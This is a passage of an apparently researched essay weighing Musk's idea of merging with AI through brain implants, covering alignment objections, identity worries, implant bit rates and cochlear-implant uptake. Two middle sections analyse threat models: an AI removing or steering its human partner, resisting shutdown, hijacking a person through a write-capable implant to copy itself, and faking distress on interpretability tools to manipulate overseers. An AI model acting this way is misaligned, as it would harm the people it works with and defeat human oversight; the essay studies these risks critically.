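and the right-hand side depends only on the brain. A more powerful machine does nothing to raise it, while the model has the AI's ability growing exponentially. Kitamura's suggested remedy is to enlarge the biological side with organoids, which are pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells, although he assumes that larger ones would pose a greater risk to a person's identity.

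The model contains no data, and its conclusion follows almost directly from one assumption, that whatever makes consent valid must happen in the user's brain. Musk would reject that assumption, since he expects the machine to become part of the mind that consents. But the model does show that he has to defend either a merged system limited by the brain's need to approve each important decision, or one in which the machine decides some things by itself.

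A pair could be almost as fast as an AI alone if the person only set the aims and intervened now and then, as advocates could propose, but the AI would then be acting alone nearly all the time and the person would be an ordinary overseer. Governments might instead forbid AI to work without a human partner, so that pairs would face no faster competitors. But a world able to enforce that rule could probably also slow AI down, which Musk's argument assumes nobody can do.

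### Why an AI might get rid of its human half

A human partner whose aims differ from the AI's would be a bigger obstacle to it than one who is only slow. If the person can change what the AI does, they will sometimes stop it from reaching its goal. An AI that pursues its goal as far as it can, which niplav calls a maximiser, would therefore do better with the person gone or powerless. Alignment researchers call removing the human a convergent instrumental strategy because it helps with almost any goal that differs from the person's. If the AI needs the person, perhaps because the law requires a human signature, it has a reason to keep and steer them.

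niplav concludes that merging can help only if the AI is already aligned or is not a maximiser. The second condition leaves advocates some room. Many AI systems don't pursue a single goal with such persistence, and the objection has less force against them. But in 2021 niplav described the exact design of a capable system that reliably isn't a maximiser as an open problem, and nothing about an implant would help to solve it.

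In *Human Compatible*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) describes a machine that would have a reason to keep its human. He proposes that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, and that it should start out uncertain what they are. If a person reached for the off switch, such a machine would treat that as information about those preferences. Suppose it estimates that a plan has a 70% chance of gaining its owner 10 points and a 30% chance of losing them 20. If it goes ahead, the expected gain is 1 point (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20). If it lets the owner switch it off whenever the plan is bad, the bad cases count as zero and the expected gain rises to 7, so the machine does better by its own objective when the switch works.

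The advantage disappears if the machine becomes certain that the plan is good, and it shrinks if the owner often misjudges plans. Still, this design is the best answer to niplav's objection because it changes the machine's goal. But it works just as well with a switch on the wall as with an implant. An implant might help the machine learn its owner's preferences, but the safety would come from the machine's design, and anyone who could build such a machine would already have solved much of the alignment problem.

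Russell thinks people would have almost no chance of controlling a highly intelligent machine if they had to take the machine as given, so he wants researchers to design it differently from the start. Merging instead alters people and leaves the machine as it is. Russell remarks that if people need brain surgery to survive a technology they built, they have probably gone wrong earlier. Musk might well agree, but answer that it is too late to go back.

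### A way into the brain

Musk's extra layer would have to write to the brain as well as read from it. Many safety plans start by limiting what an untrusted AI can reach, for instance by keeping it away from robots and factories. An implant that writes to the brain would connect the AI to a person who can walk into a factory. niplav worries that an AI could take control of that person and use them to start copies of itself on other computers.

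People evolved some defences against manipulation through speech because their ancestors lived among others who lied to them, but they had no need to evolve defences against hostile signals sent straight to their neurons. Engineers could restrict an implant to a few bits and a small region of the brain, but this would make it less useful, and niplav doubts that it would be enough, since brain regions aren't isolated from one another. This is speculation about future devices, as present implants are far too crude to take anyone over.

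Erler and Müller warn that a malicious third party could hijack an interface and harm its user or others. In *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, the philosopher Susan Schneider told Horgan that without legal safeguards dictatorships would gain "the ultimate mind control device".

An implant that only reads brain activity avoids most of this. niplav agrees that it would rule out a direct takeover, although it might still teach an AI a lot about human psychology. The objection therefore doesn't apply to the modest proposals to use brain recordings as training data, but it does apply to Musk's, because a layer that could never send anything to the brain would hardly feel like part of the person's mind.

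Removing write access would still leave other ways to manipulate an overseer. niplav imagines an AI that knows which tools people use to look inside it and changes its own internal settings so that the tools display something upsetting, such as apparent signs that it suffers from its lack of freedom. An overseer at a desk could be manipulated this way too, but would at least know that the message came from the machine. If merging worked as Urban describes, the person would mistake the AI's suggestions for their own thoughts and might not check them.

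### Whether the merged would still be themselves

A merge that worked perfectly might still not protect the people who went through it. In *Mind Design*, an extract from her book *Artificial You*, Schneider argues that someone who enhances their brain radically enough may end their own life without knowing it. In her interview with Horgan, she gives the example of an imaginary product called Merge, which moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years.

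Schneider has two worries about such a product. The first is that a person may not be able to exist without a working brain of their own, in which case replacing too much of it with chips would kill them. She calls this "brain drain". The second is that chips may not be able to support conscious experience, in which case the customer's behaviour would continue with nobody there to experience anything. In *The Future of the Mind*, Schneider (2019) asks about someone who adds one chip after another, "At what point will you even be you?" Robitzki reports in *Scientist* that she also wrote in the *Financial Times* that merging could amount to "suicide for the human mind".

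Schneider rejects the reply, made by many enthusiasts, that the mind is like a program, which can move to new hardware and remain the same. She thinks that if a machine scanned someone's brain, destroyed it and ran the result on a computer, this would at best create a double, and the original person would be dead.

Her argument is much stronger against replacing a brain than against adding to one. Neuralink's implant leaves almost all of the brain in place, and Musk describes an extra layer on top of the existing ones. Her argument would be a serious problem for his proposal only if the new layer did so much of a person's thinking that the old layers hardly mattered, which is roughly the future Kurzweil predicts.

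Schneider suggests that if surgeons replaced a part of the brain that underlies conscious experience with a chip, and nothing seemed to be missing, that would be evidence that such a chip can support consciousness. Existing implants don't provide this test. Cochlear and retinal implants send signals to the brain, which still produces the experience, and a deep brain stimulator changes the activity of neurons without replacing them. Schneider calls herself a transhumanist, meaning someone who hopes that technology will extend human life and abilities, and says she would gladly accept many enhancements if she could be sure of remaining herself.

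Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies human extinction, argues in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (2026) that the extreme version of merging would not preserve humanity. Torres cites Altman, who told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that this version was to upload brains to the cloud, and that he would love it. Uploaded minds would have no bodies, would not age and could share memories. Torres thinks they would be so unlike people that they would count as a new species, "digital posthumans", so humanity would have escaped replacement by machines only by turning into something else. Torres also doubts that most people would get the chance to upload, because somebody would own the computers that ran the uploaded minds.

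The usual reply is that people have always joined themselves to their tools. Torres accepts the history behind it, from the stone tools of *Homo habilis* to pacemakers, cochlear implants and phones that store everyone's number. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a stronger version of this argument in 1998. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he needs to know in a notebook and consults it as readily as others consult their memories. They argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind. If they are right, the skull was never the boundary of the person, and an implant would not cross a boundary that a notebook hadn't already crossed.

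Torres answers that some technologies improve human life and others would replace it with a different kind of life. The distinction is sensible, but it counts against uploading far more than against implants, and Altman has used the word "merge" for everything from uploading to friendship with a chatbot. Torres treats the milder forms as steps towards the extreme one, on the evidence that people already depend heavily on AI. When Torres asked a class of 350 students whether they knew of a classmate who had used a chatbot to write an entire assignment, about two-thirds raised their hands. This suggests that the practice was common knowledge, but it doesn't measure how many students had done it, and using a chatbot for assignments did not bring any of them closer to being uploaded.

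Otto's notebook is a good answer to the fear that any close connection with a machine ends a person's humanity, but not to the fear that the machine is unsafe, because a notebook has no aims and never rewrites itself to please or mislead its owner. *Position* (2026), a paper subtitled *AI as Part of Self*, accepts that people can design the boundary between a mind and an AI, but warns that if they move it, they may lose the skills they hand over and come to treat the AI as the authority on what is true. The paper argues that alignment researchers overlook these failures when they treat the AI as a separate agent, and that they should study the person and the AI as one system, with deliberate limits and oversight built into the connection. This is probably the most defensible form of merging, but it requires people to keep the connection safe as well as the AI.

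### What eyes and hands already do

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the dangers of AI to a wide audience, doubted that many healthy people would get brain implants any time soon. The risks he listed included infection, bleeding, electrodes that move out of place and a decline in mental abilities. In one study he cited, Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than a comparison group on verbal fluency, selective attention, colour naming and verbal memory. Healthy people have less to gain from surgery, and Bostrom thought they could get most of the benefits more safely from a computer outside the body.

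Better surgery does less to answer Bostrom's argument about information. The retina already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and a large area of cortex specialises in interpreting them. Sending in more data would not make anyone think much faster unless engineers also upgraded the parts of the brain that interpret it, which make up most of the brain. By then they would more or less have built an artificial mind, and Bostrom saw no reason to implant it in a person.

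As niplav points out, Bostrom's chapter is about whether brain-computer interfaces could produce superintelligence, with little on whether the result would be aligned. But Musk's argument depends on implants keeping people roughly level with AI, and Bostrom's doubts about interfaces count directly against that.

Musk could reply that his complaint is mainly about output. People take in far more through their eyes than they can say or type, so the retina figure doesn't show that they can already communicate fast enough. But an implant that carried decisions out of the brain faster would help only people who already make decisions faster than they can speak or type them.

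## How much information an implant can carry

Musk said at a 2017 conference in Dubai that people put out about 10 bits per second when they speak or type, Dezeen reported. Neuroscientists who have measured human behaviour arrive at about the same figure, but some disagree with Musk about the cause. He blames the mouth and fingers, which an implant could bypass. If the limit is instead how fast the brain decides what to say or do, an implant would have little more to send.

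### Counting bits

A choice among N equally likely options takes log₂(N) bits, so a choice among four takes two bits. For cursor control, researchers often calculate the rate B in bits per second as

B = log₂(N − 1) · (right − wrong) / t

where N is the number of targets on the screen, t is the time in seconds, and "right" and "wrong" count the user's selections. The formula has N − 1 because one key on a keyboard must serve for deleting. It subtracts wrong selections because each one costs another selection to undo.

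Neuralink's participants measure their performance with a game called Webgrid, in which they click on whichever square of a grid lights up. The grid has 30 rows of 30 squares, according to *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*, a page on the fan site ElonX. With 900 targets, each correct click counts as 9.8 bits, and wrong clicks are subtracted from correct ones. Someone who makes 60 correct clicks and 5 wrong ones in a minute scores 9.8 × 55/60, or about 9 bits per second.

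Written language needs a different calculation because readers can guess much of it in advance. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) uses a classic estimate that each character of English carries about one bit. If a word has five characters, dividing words per minute by 12 gives bits per second. A fast typist at 120 words per minute produces 10 bits per second, and a speaker at a comfortable 160 produces about 13.

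Scores on these two scales can't be compared directly. A person who clicks one key per second on an on-screen keyboard writes 12 words per minute, or about one bit per second of English. The same pace on Webgrid would score nearly 10 bits per second. Webgrid also chooses the target for the player, so a high score is evidence of fast, precise pointing but not of fast decisions.

### Cursors and keyboards

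In a Stanford trial published in 2017, three people with implants controlled a cursor at 3.7, 2.2 and 1.4 bits per second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Singer-Clark and colleagues described a cursor decoder with which a man with ALS averages 2.9 bits per second.

Neuralink's participants have done much better. ElonX's *Neuralink statistics*, last updated in January 2026, lists personal records for six of them, from 4.93 to 10.39 bits per second. Arbaugh's is 9.51. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) cites a company figure of 8 to 10 for able-bodied people using a mouse, so the best implant users can now point about as fast as most people. This comparison somewhat favors the implant, because it sets personal records against ordinary speeds. The best score at Neuralink itself, presumably set with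 a mouse, is 17.1 on a slightly larger grid.

Musk predicted in 2024 that the company would beat the world record by orders of magnitude in the coming years. By early 2026 its best score was a little under three times the best from the Stanford trial. Scores for pointing may not rise much further, because the user still has to see each target and aim at it.

Implants for typing have improved more slowly than implants for pointing. Wang and colleagues note that as early as 1992, an interface that detected which symbol a person was looking at let people with ALS write more than 10 words per minute. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes the newest design, which assigns each letter to a finger position. Users try to move their fingers as if typing, and a language model corrects the resulting text. One of the two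 participants reached 22 words per minute with 1.6% of words wrong, after as few as 30 practice sentences. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* reports that this participant had a spinal cord injury and could still speak. Dictation would presumably have been several times faster for this person.

Some companies use other kinds of electrode. Synchron threads a mesh of electrodes into a blood vessel beside the motor cortex, which avoids opening the skull but gives a blurrier signal. Its first two users, in Australia, typed about 14 and 20 correct characters per minute. They moved the cursor with an eye tracker and clicked with the implant. In 2025 a Shanghai team reported decoding spoken Mandarin from a patient with epilepsy at about 50 characters per minute, roughly a fifth of normal talking speed.

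### Speech

Speech decoders are faster than keyboards because the user tries to say whole sentences. In 2021, David Moses and colleagues in San Francisco decoded a man's attempts to speak, using a 50-word vocabulary. Two years later, Francis Willett's team at Stanford and Sean Metzger's in San Francisco both passed 60 words per minute, though about a quarter of the words were wrong. Nicholas Card and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, reduced the error rate to 2.5% in 2024. The review *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) collects most of these early figures. Each row below describes a single participant.

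| Team and year | Vocabulary | Words per minute | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 2021 | 50 | 15 | 26% |
| Stanford, 2023 | 125,000 | 62 | 24% |
| San Francisco, 2023 | 1,024 | 78 | 25% |
| Davis, 2024 | 125,000 | 32 | 2.5% |
| Davis, 2026, speaking aloud | 125,000 | 31 | under 1% |
| Davis, 2026, mouthing silently | 125,000 | 50 | 3.5% |
| Neuralink, 2026 | 125,000 | 75 | 5.8% |

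These speeds mean less when the vocabulary is small. A decoder that knows only 50 words can do well on a test made of those words, but it can't produce any other word its user wants to say. *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) criticizes the usual measures for this reason and proposes scoring every decoder against the full range of things its user might want to say. Familiar test sentences can also inflate results. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), another review, covers a system that turned brain signals into a voice with a delay of about one second. It reached 91 words per minute with 50 set phrases but only 47.5 with a vocabulary of 1,024 words, and the sentences in the 1,024-word test had each appeared an average of about seven times in its training data.

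The three Davis results come from the same man, whose case is good evidence of where the limits were. On the second day of use, in its first test with the large vocabulary, his decoder got 9.8% of words wrong. Better software and more data brought that below 1% with the same 256 electrodes. He also became faster by changing how he spoke. Card and colleagues report that he switched from trying to produce sound to mouthing words silently, which tired him less, and his everyday speed rose from about 30 words per minute to more than 50. His damaged speech muscles had been slowing him down, and the implant let him partly do without them. Over nearly two years he averaged 56 words per minute, or 4.7 bits per second.

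Neuralink announced on 28 October 2026 that one person with ALS had reached 75 words per minute (about 6 bits per second) in the first week of use. IT之家's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) notes that the trial plans to include about six people and mainly measures safety over the first year. Huxiu points out that the company has not said whether 75 was a peak or an average, or whether the participant was reading set sentences. Even so, the speed is remarkable for a first week, and an error rate of one word in 17 would leave most sentences understandable.

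Another American company, Paradromics, claims in *Think Fast* that its Connexus implant can carry more than 200 bits per second, over 20 times the first reported performance of Neuralink's implant. According to a poster from Paradromics (2026), the company played sounds to sheep and measured how much information about those sounds it could recover from their auditory cortex. Two animals averaged 202 and 230 bits per second. This is a reasonable test of the hardware, but the sheep were only listening. The first long-term human user received Connexus in June 2026, and by September she was using it to choose her own words and talk to her grandchildren on the phone. Paradromics gave no speed in its announcement.

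### Ten bits per second

The best speech decoder is still about half as fast as a healthy speaker, so better implants could do a great deal for people who can't speak. Musk's proposal depends on implants letting healthy people communicate much faster than normal speech, and Zheng and Meister give reasons to doubt that they could.

People don't seem to take in and remember information much faster than they can act on it, as they should if slow muscles were the problem. In blindfolded speedcubing, a player studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so remembering one takes 65 bits. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second, and then took slightly longer to make the moves. Competitors who memorise the order of a shuffled pack of cards reach about 18 bits per second, with no need to move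 quickly. The same approach gives 10 bits per second for a champion of the video game StarCraft and about 5 for memorising strings of ones and zeros.

The senses take in far more than this. Zheng and Meister estimate that the colour-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit 1.6 billion bits per second. The retina compresses the signal to 100 million or less before it leaves the eye, and the person uses about 10. Nobody knows why the brain discards so much. Part of the explanation seems to be that people can only think about one thing at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another, although a player who could examine a hundred lines at once would have an enormous advantage. Zheng and Meister suggest that brains first evolved to steer a body towards food, and a body can only go one way at a time.

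"The Unbearable Slowness of Being" uses the term "the Musk illusion" for people's sense that their inner life is much richer than they can express. A person could think any one of perhaps a thousand things in the next second, and this feels like thinking all of them at once. The paper predicts that Musk, with a Neuralink implant, would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, so he might as well use a telephone.

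*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) notes that the exact number is open to dispute. Zheng and Meister's table includes 39 bits per second for speech in 17 languages and 28 to 45 for reading. The speech figure is higher than their figure of 13 mainly because it takes less account of the context that makes words predictable. But a limit of 50 would hardly help Musk's case, because an ideal implant would then make a fast typist five times faster. By niplav's argument, that gain would last about 14 months against an AI whose output doubled every six months.

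Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objected that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals that keep people upright and let them recover from a stumble. Including these would give a "vastly higher bit rate", he told The New York Times (2024), but he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. Paradromics' *The Case for High-Data-Rate BCIs* tries to estimate the missing part. It assumes 14 groups of joints with ten possible positions each, updated ten times a second, which gives 14 × log₂(10) × 10, or about 465 bits per second. This calculation treats each position as independent of the last, but an elbow's current position predicts very well where it will be a tenth of a second later. The true figure must therefore be lower, though probably still well above 10 bits per second. This is a good reason to want many electrodes in an implant that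 controls a robotic arm or an exoskeleton, but it doesn't show that anyone could give an AI instructions at 465 bits per second.

A more serious difficulty is that all the measurements come from people using ordinary bodies to do set tasks, so they could miss plans or ideas that form faster in the brain but are never expressed. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts that whether such thoughts exist is an open empirical question but doubts that they could be thousands of times faster. Brain rhythms have kept much the same timing across mammals whose brains differ several-thousandfold in size, perhaps because their muscles work at similar speeds. A brain that evolved to control a body at that pace would have had little use for much faster intentions.

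Jiang still sees good reasons to add electrodes. Brain signals are noisy and spread over many cells, so recovering even a slow stream of words accurately may require recording from a very large number of cells. More electrodes would also pick up things the user never meant to send, such as fatigue, a flash of disgust or a word they considered and rejected. The speed of conscious thought doesn't limit these signals, which could be valuable to researchers who want brain data for training AI. An overseer's instructions are different because the overseer has to choose them. Even if a decoder predicts an instruction before the overseer has settled on it, someone still has to confirm the prediction at the speed of thought.

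### Sending signals in

One big advantage of reading from the brain over writing to it is that software can do most of the learning. The man in Davis could control a cursor within a minute. When an implant sends signals into the brain, the brain has to learn what they mean. Adults who lost their hearing after learning to talk usually need several months to a year to get the most out of a cochlear implant, and people who were deaf from early childhood and get one as adults often never understand much speech through it.

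Cochlear implants also show that adding electrodes can soon stop helping. The salty fluid in the cochlea conducts electricity, so current from neighbouring electrodes spreads to many of the same nerve cells. In 2001 Lendra Friesen, Robert Shannon and colleagues tested how well people with implants understood speech against background noise with different numbers of electrodes switched on. Scores stopped improving at around eight electrodes, although the devices had about 20. People with normal hearing who listened to a simulation of an implant kept improving up to about 20 channels. Later studies found that some users whose electrodes lie very close to the nerve benefit from as many as 16.

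A cochlear implant with eight channels is enough for many users to follow a conversation in a quiet room, because speech is so predictable that listeners can fill in what is missing. Music and conversation in a noisy restaurant are much harder to follow. So the implant works well partly because users already know the language, but nobody has similar experience interpreting the internal states of an AI.

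Artificial vision is cruder. Most visual implants produce phosphenes, which are spots or smears of light that the wearer has to piece together into a scene. Each electrode excites many cells that would normally carry different signals, so phosphenes don't combine neatly like pixels on a screen. Wearers of the Argus II, an earlier retinal implant with 60 electrodes, saw blurred streaks more often than dots. PRIMA's chip does better, but its picture is already nearly as sharp as its pixel width of a tenth of a millimetre allows.

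Implants in the visual cortex could help people whose eyes or optic nerves no longer work. In 2021 Eduardo Fernández and colleagues in Spain reported on a blind woman who had 96 electrodes in her visual cortex for six months. She learned to recognise some letters and the edges of objects. Neuralink has put a visual implant into a blind domestic cat, but still lists its human trial as upcoming.

Zheng and Meister think that much of this effort is misdirected. If people use only about 10 bits per second of what they see, a computer could identify the objects in front of a blind person and describe them aloud. They wrote before the PRIMA results, and their verdict that retinal implants had been "altogether unsuccessful" now looks too harsh. A spoken description is also a poor substitute for seeing a face. But an overseer needs to take in facts, and speech and text already convey those much better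 than any implant.

Sending information to the brain sometimes improves performance. In 2021 Sharlene Flesher and colleagues gave a paralysed man a sense of touch from a robotic arm by stimulating the part of his cortex that handles feeling in the hand. This roughly halved the time he needed to pick up and move objects. The stimulation restored a kind of feedback that most people get from their own hands.

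Putting whole skills into the brain is much further off. A pianist's skill depends on the size of their hands, the strength of their fingers and years of hearing and correcting mistakes, so copying the activity of one pianist's cortex into someone else would not enable that person to play. Jiang expects stimulation to speed up practice without replacing it, and leaves open whether an implant could ever write facts or abstract ideas.

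### Thinking better

No implant is known to have improved a healthy person's thinking, or to have made a patient think better than healthy people do. Patients have come closest to matching able-bodied people in their cursor scores, which measure pointing.

There is some evidence that implants can improve thinking in people with damaged or diseased brains. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues worked with eight epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a region essential for forming memories. They recorded the patterns of firing that came before each patient's correct answers in a memory test, then played those patterns back as electrical pulses while the patient tried to memorise new pictures. The patients scored about 35% higher than they did without stimulation. Epilepsy often harms memory, so these patients had room to improve. The details of the stimulation seem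 to matter a great deal, because Joshua Jacobs and colleagues found in 2016 that simpler pulses to the hippocampus and the area next to it made patients' memory worse.

Nicholas Schiff and colleagues reported in 2023 on five people with lasting problems after serious brain injuries. Stimulators in the thalamus, which helps keep the rest of the brain alert, made them about a third faster on average at a test of joining numbers and letters in alternating order. All five were regaining some of the ability they had lost to injury, and the trial could not show whether the same stimulation would help an uninjured brain.

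## How fast implants have spread

An implant can protect only the people who have one, so Musk's plan depends on how fast implants can spread. The best evidence comes from the cochlear implant, which has the longest history and by far the most users.

### A million cochlear implants

Cochlear implants took about six decades to get from the first attempts to a million devices. ASHA (2023), the American professional body for audiologists and speech therapists, dates the first operation to 25 February 1957. Goins and Mankekar note that some people do not count it, because the electrode touched the hearing nerve without entering the cochlea. If only implants inside the cochlea count, the history starts with House's two patients in 1961. Fan-Gang Zeng (2022), in *Celebrating the one millionth cochlear implant*, put the number of users at one million. The number of people is probably lower, since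 about 30% of the devices are in people who have one in each ear, which would mean some 850,000 people for a million implants.

The number of implants grew from two in 1961 to a million in 2022, which is about 19 doublings, or one every 3.2 years. Growth tends to slow once a country has an established programme. Ciminello, Cuda and colleagues (2025), in *Trends and Incidence of Hearing Implant Utilization in Italy*, examined the records of nearly every Italian hospital stay from 2001 to 2023. Surgeons put in 537 cochlear implants in 2001 and 1,595 in 2023. That is growth of about 5% a year, which doubles the yearly number every 14 years. Some of the increase came from looser rules, as doctors began to accept people with some remaining hearing or one good ear. They also began to operate on people over 80, who had no cochlear implant operations in 2001 and 43 in 2023.

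Most of this slow spread happened after the device worked well. According to Zeng, the average user can repeat 70 to 80% of sentences correctly in a quiet room, a figure that has hardly changed since the early 1990s. Surgeons have therefore had a proven treatment for a serious disability for about thirty years, but most of the people it could help still don't have it.

### Who has one

The uptake rate is the share of eligible people who have a device. D'Haese, Van de Heyning and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in Adult Cochlear Implant Access and Uptake Across Ten Years*, looked for published estimates and found only 15 usable papers, whose methods differed so much that the estimates for Sweden ranged from 1% to 13%. The team therefore calculated its own rates for ten countries and for the world, dividing the number of implants as of the end of 2019 by the number of people with profound or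 complete deafness. It took the deafness figures from the Global Burden of Disease study, a large international project that estimates how common illnesses and disabilities are.

| Place | Implants by 2019 | Uptake rate |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 24,319 | 25% |
| Netherlands | 8,162 | 21% |
| Switzerland | 3,882 | 19.6% |
| Finland | 1,801 | 12.8% |
| Spain | 14,000 | 11.3% |
| United States | 183,100 | 10% |
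| United Kingdom | 18,000 | 5.9% |
| Brazil | 11,024 | 1.9% |
| Japan | 12,000 | 1.5% |
| South Africa | 2,877 | 1% |
| World | 736,000 | 2.5% |

These numbers are rough. Some national totals came from internet searches and personal messages that nobody could check. Most totals count devices, so a person with two implants counts twice, and correcting for this would lower the world figure to about 2.1%. The team also left out people with severe but not profound deafness, many of whom now qualify for implants, and including them would lower the rates further. A few profoundly deaf people can't use an implant because their hearing nerve is missing or damaged, and excluding them would raise the rates.

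D'Haese works for MED-EL, an Austrian company that profits from selling cochlear implants, which is a reason to be careful with the paper's call for more screening and referral. It is a weaker reason to doubt the low rates, because the main errors in the calculation make uptake look higher than it is. *Cochlear implantation in the world's largest medical device market* (Sorkin, 2013) gave an even lower estimate for the United States, where about 70,000 of the 1.2 million people who might have benefited in 2009 had an implant, or just under 6%.

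The world figure is low partly because around 80% of people with hearing loss live in poor and middle-income countries, where even a hearing aid can be hard to get. But Japan's rate is below Brazil's, even though Japan is rich and has public health insurance for everyone. Japanese surgeons do more implant operations than they used to, but the number of very deaf old people is growing faster.

The averages also combine very different rates for children and adults. *Cochlear Implant Access in Six Developed Countries* (Sorkin and Buchman, 2016) compares estimates from specialists in Australia, Austria, Germany, Sweden, the UK and the US about their own countries. In Australia, 98% of candidates under three received an implant in 2013. Sweden and the UK reached 90% or more of children, Germany about 65% and the US about half. Among adults who qualified, the rate was below 10% in all six countries.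 In Australia, it was 5% for people aged 18 to 29 and 0.3% for those aged 65 to 74.

Doctors have medical reasons to operate on deaf children early, but much of the gap between children and adults comes from how hospitals find candidates. Staff in all six countries test at least 90% of babies for hearing loss in their first month. In Australia, an adviser then contacts the family of any baby who fails the test, so nobody has to persuade parents one by one to look into implants. Public funding covers the implant. Adults are not tested or contacted in this way.

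Screening newborns for hearing loss does not ensure that deaf children get implants. American hospitals tested 7.5% of newborns in 1997 and 97% ten years later, yet only about half of the children who qualified had an implant. Sorkin cites a survey in which 31% of parents of children with implants had heard about the option from their state-assigned specialist. In Colorado, where advisers give families fuller information, 86% of profoundly deaf children had an implant by age seven. Insurers in most states follow the same medical criteria, so information probably explains a good part of the difference.

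Sorkin has led the American Cochlear Implant Alliance, which promotes the devices. She and Buchman treat a low uptake rate as a failure of access, and they partly blame opposition from the Deaf community, people who share a sign language and a culture. But some families surely knew about implants and declined them, and an uptake rate doesn't distinguish these families from those who had never heard of implants.

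### Why adults go without

Adults with severe hearing loss are generally willing to use devices. About 75% of those with the worst hearing use hearing aids, D'Haese and colleagues report, but even in Australia only a quarter of profoundly deaf people have an implant. Many hearing aid users go without an implant, although it would often help them more.

One reason is that doctors and audiologists rarely refer them to a surgeon. Family doctors seldom test hearing, and they usually see patients face to face in a quiet room, where it is easy to miss how little someone hears. Specialists don't refer many patients either. In a survey that Sorkin describes, 70 American ear, nose and throat doctors had referred 3% of their 13,662 patients with moderate to profound hearing loss in both ears. Not all of those patients would have qualified, but 3% is still very few. Audiologists often keep adjusting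 a hearing aid long after it has stopped helping much. After a clinic in Yorkshire taught local audiologists which patients qualify for an implant, adult referrals in the region at least doubled.

Public ignorance is harder to fix. *Barriers to Cochlear Implant Uptake in Adults*, a review of 68 articles by Neukam, Kunnath and colleagues, cites a finding that only 12% of the general population knew about cochlear implants. Some people wrongly believed that surgeons had to replace the internal part every three to five years. Publicity has done little to change this. An awareness day increased Google searches for about a week, and a campaign in newspapers and specialist magazines had no lasting effect.

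Money also affects uptake, but less than one might expect. The National Health Service provides cochlear implants "entirely free of charge" to everyone who meets its criteria (Raine, *Cochlear implants in the United Kingdom*, 2013), yet the British rate is still about 6%. However, the criteria are strict, and British surgeons were doing only 1,200 to 1,300 of these operations a year in the early 2010s. Australian clinics have lacked the funds and staff to keep up with demand. According to MED-EL's *World Cochlear Implant Day 2023* (2023), insurers and health services pay for nearly all children's implants but often not for adults'. Yet some places with poor uptake have no waiting list for adults.

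Other people know about the implant and could get it, but still hesitate. Recipients later told researchers that they had worried most about how it would sound, whether it would work, the surgery, and not being able to undo it. They also feared losing their remaining hearing, which the operation can destroy. Neukam and colleagues found that adults get an implant, on average, 24 to 30 years after their hearing loss begins. A healthy person considering an implant would share these worries.

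### Stimulators and brain-computer interfaces

Deep brain stimulation spread faster than cochlear implants. Alim-Louis Benabid and colleagues in Grenoble began the modern version in 1987, and Andres Lozano and colleagues estimated in 2019 that more than 160,000 people had received it. That implies the number of recipients doubled about every 1.9 years. Surgeons had a head start because they already knew how to place probes deep in the brain and could adapt the battery and pulse generator from heart pacemakers.

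Even so, most people with Parkinson's disease never get a stimulator. About 8.5 million people had the disease in 2019, and doctors often estimate that 10 to 20% of patients are suitable, which would be 850,000 to 1.7 million people. If every stimulator had gone to a Parkinson's patient, and all of those patients were still alive, 9 to 19% of suitable patients would have one. The real rate must be lower, because neither assumption is true. Here too, most suitable patients go without a therapy that works and that insurers in rich countries generally cover.

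Brain-computer interfaces are at a much earlier stage. Neuralink had one participant in January 2024, three a year later, and 21 by January 2026, the last figure according to 科技区角's *中国脑机接口植入患者人数已达120人* (2026), a Chinese trade article. The same article gives a total of ten for Neuralink's rival Synchron in late 2025. By November 2026 Neuralink was reporting more than 30. Its numbers grew sevenfold in 2025 and by roughly half in the next ten months. This growth is poor evidence of either strong or weak demand, because a company and its regulators decide how many people may join a trial.

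Neuralink's pivotal trial, called LINK, could change how fast implants spread. The company is already recruiting, according to its *Apply* page, but Silverman notes that it has not announced how many people the trial will include or how long it will run. Even if the results are good, the FDA could refuse to let the company sell the implant.

On 13 March 2026 China's regulator approved NEO, a coin-sized implant made by the Shanghai company Neuracle and the first invasive brain-computer interface that any regulator has cleared for sale. NEO is for people who cannot grasp things because of neck injuries. Its electrodes rest on the brain's protective covering, and it controls an air-driven glove that closes the wearer's hand. China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026) reports that the company had tested it on 32 patients. The first paying patient had surgery on 13 July.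 By 5 December surgeons had implanted 14, or about three a month, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Brain–Computer Interface Sector Gains Momentum as 120 Patients Live With Implants* (2026).

Around 120 people in China have now lived with some kind of brain-computer interface for more than a month. Their devices come from several competing projects, including two with more than 40 implants each. The world total, including Neuralink, Synchron and a few decades of university trials, is probably in the low hundreds. The Chinese government wants rapid growth and plans to start using the country's leading homegrown system in top hospitals nationwide by 2027, according to China Daily's *Homegrown BCI system set to expand* (2026), and more than 20 Chinese hospitals already have a clinic or ward for such devices.

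### Healthy people with chips

Thousands of healthy people have chosen one electronic implant, the identity microchip, for convenience. It is about the size of a grain of rice and usually sits under the skin between thumb and forefinger. It has no battery. When the wearer holds a hand against a reader, the reader's radio field powers the chip, which sends back a number, as a door card does. The chip's spread shows how many people will put a machine in their bodies when the risk is very small, but not whether they would accept a device in the brain, because the chip doesn't connect to the nervous system.

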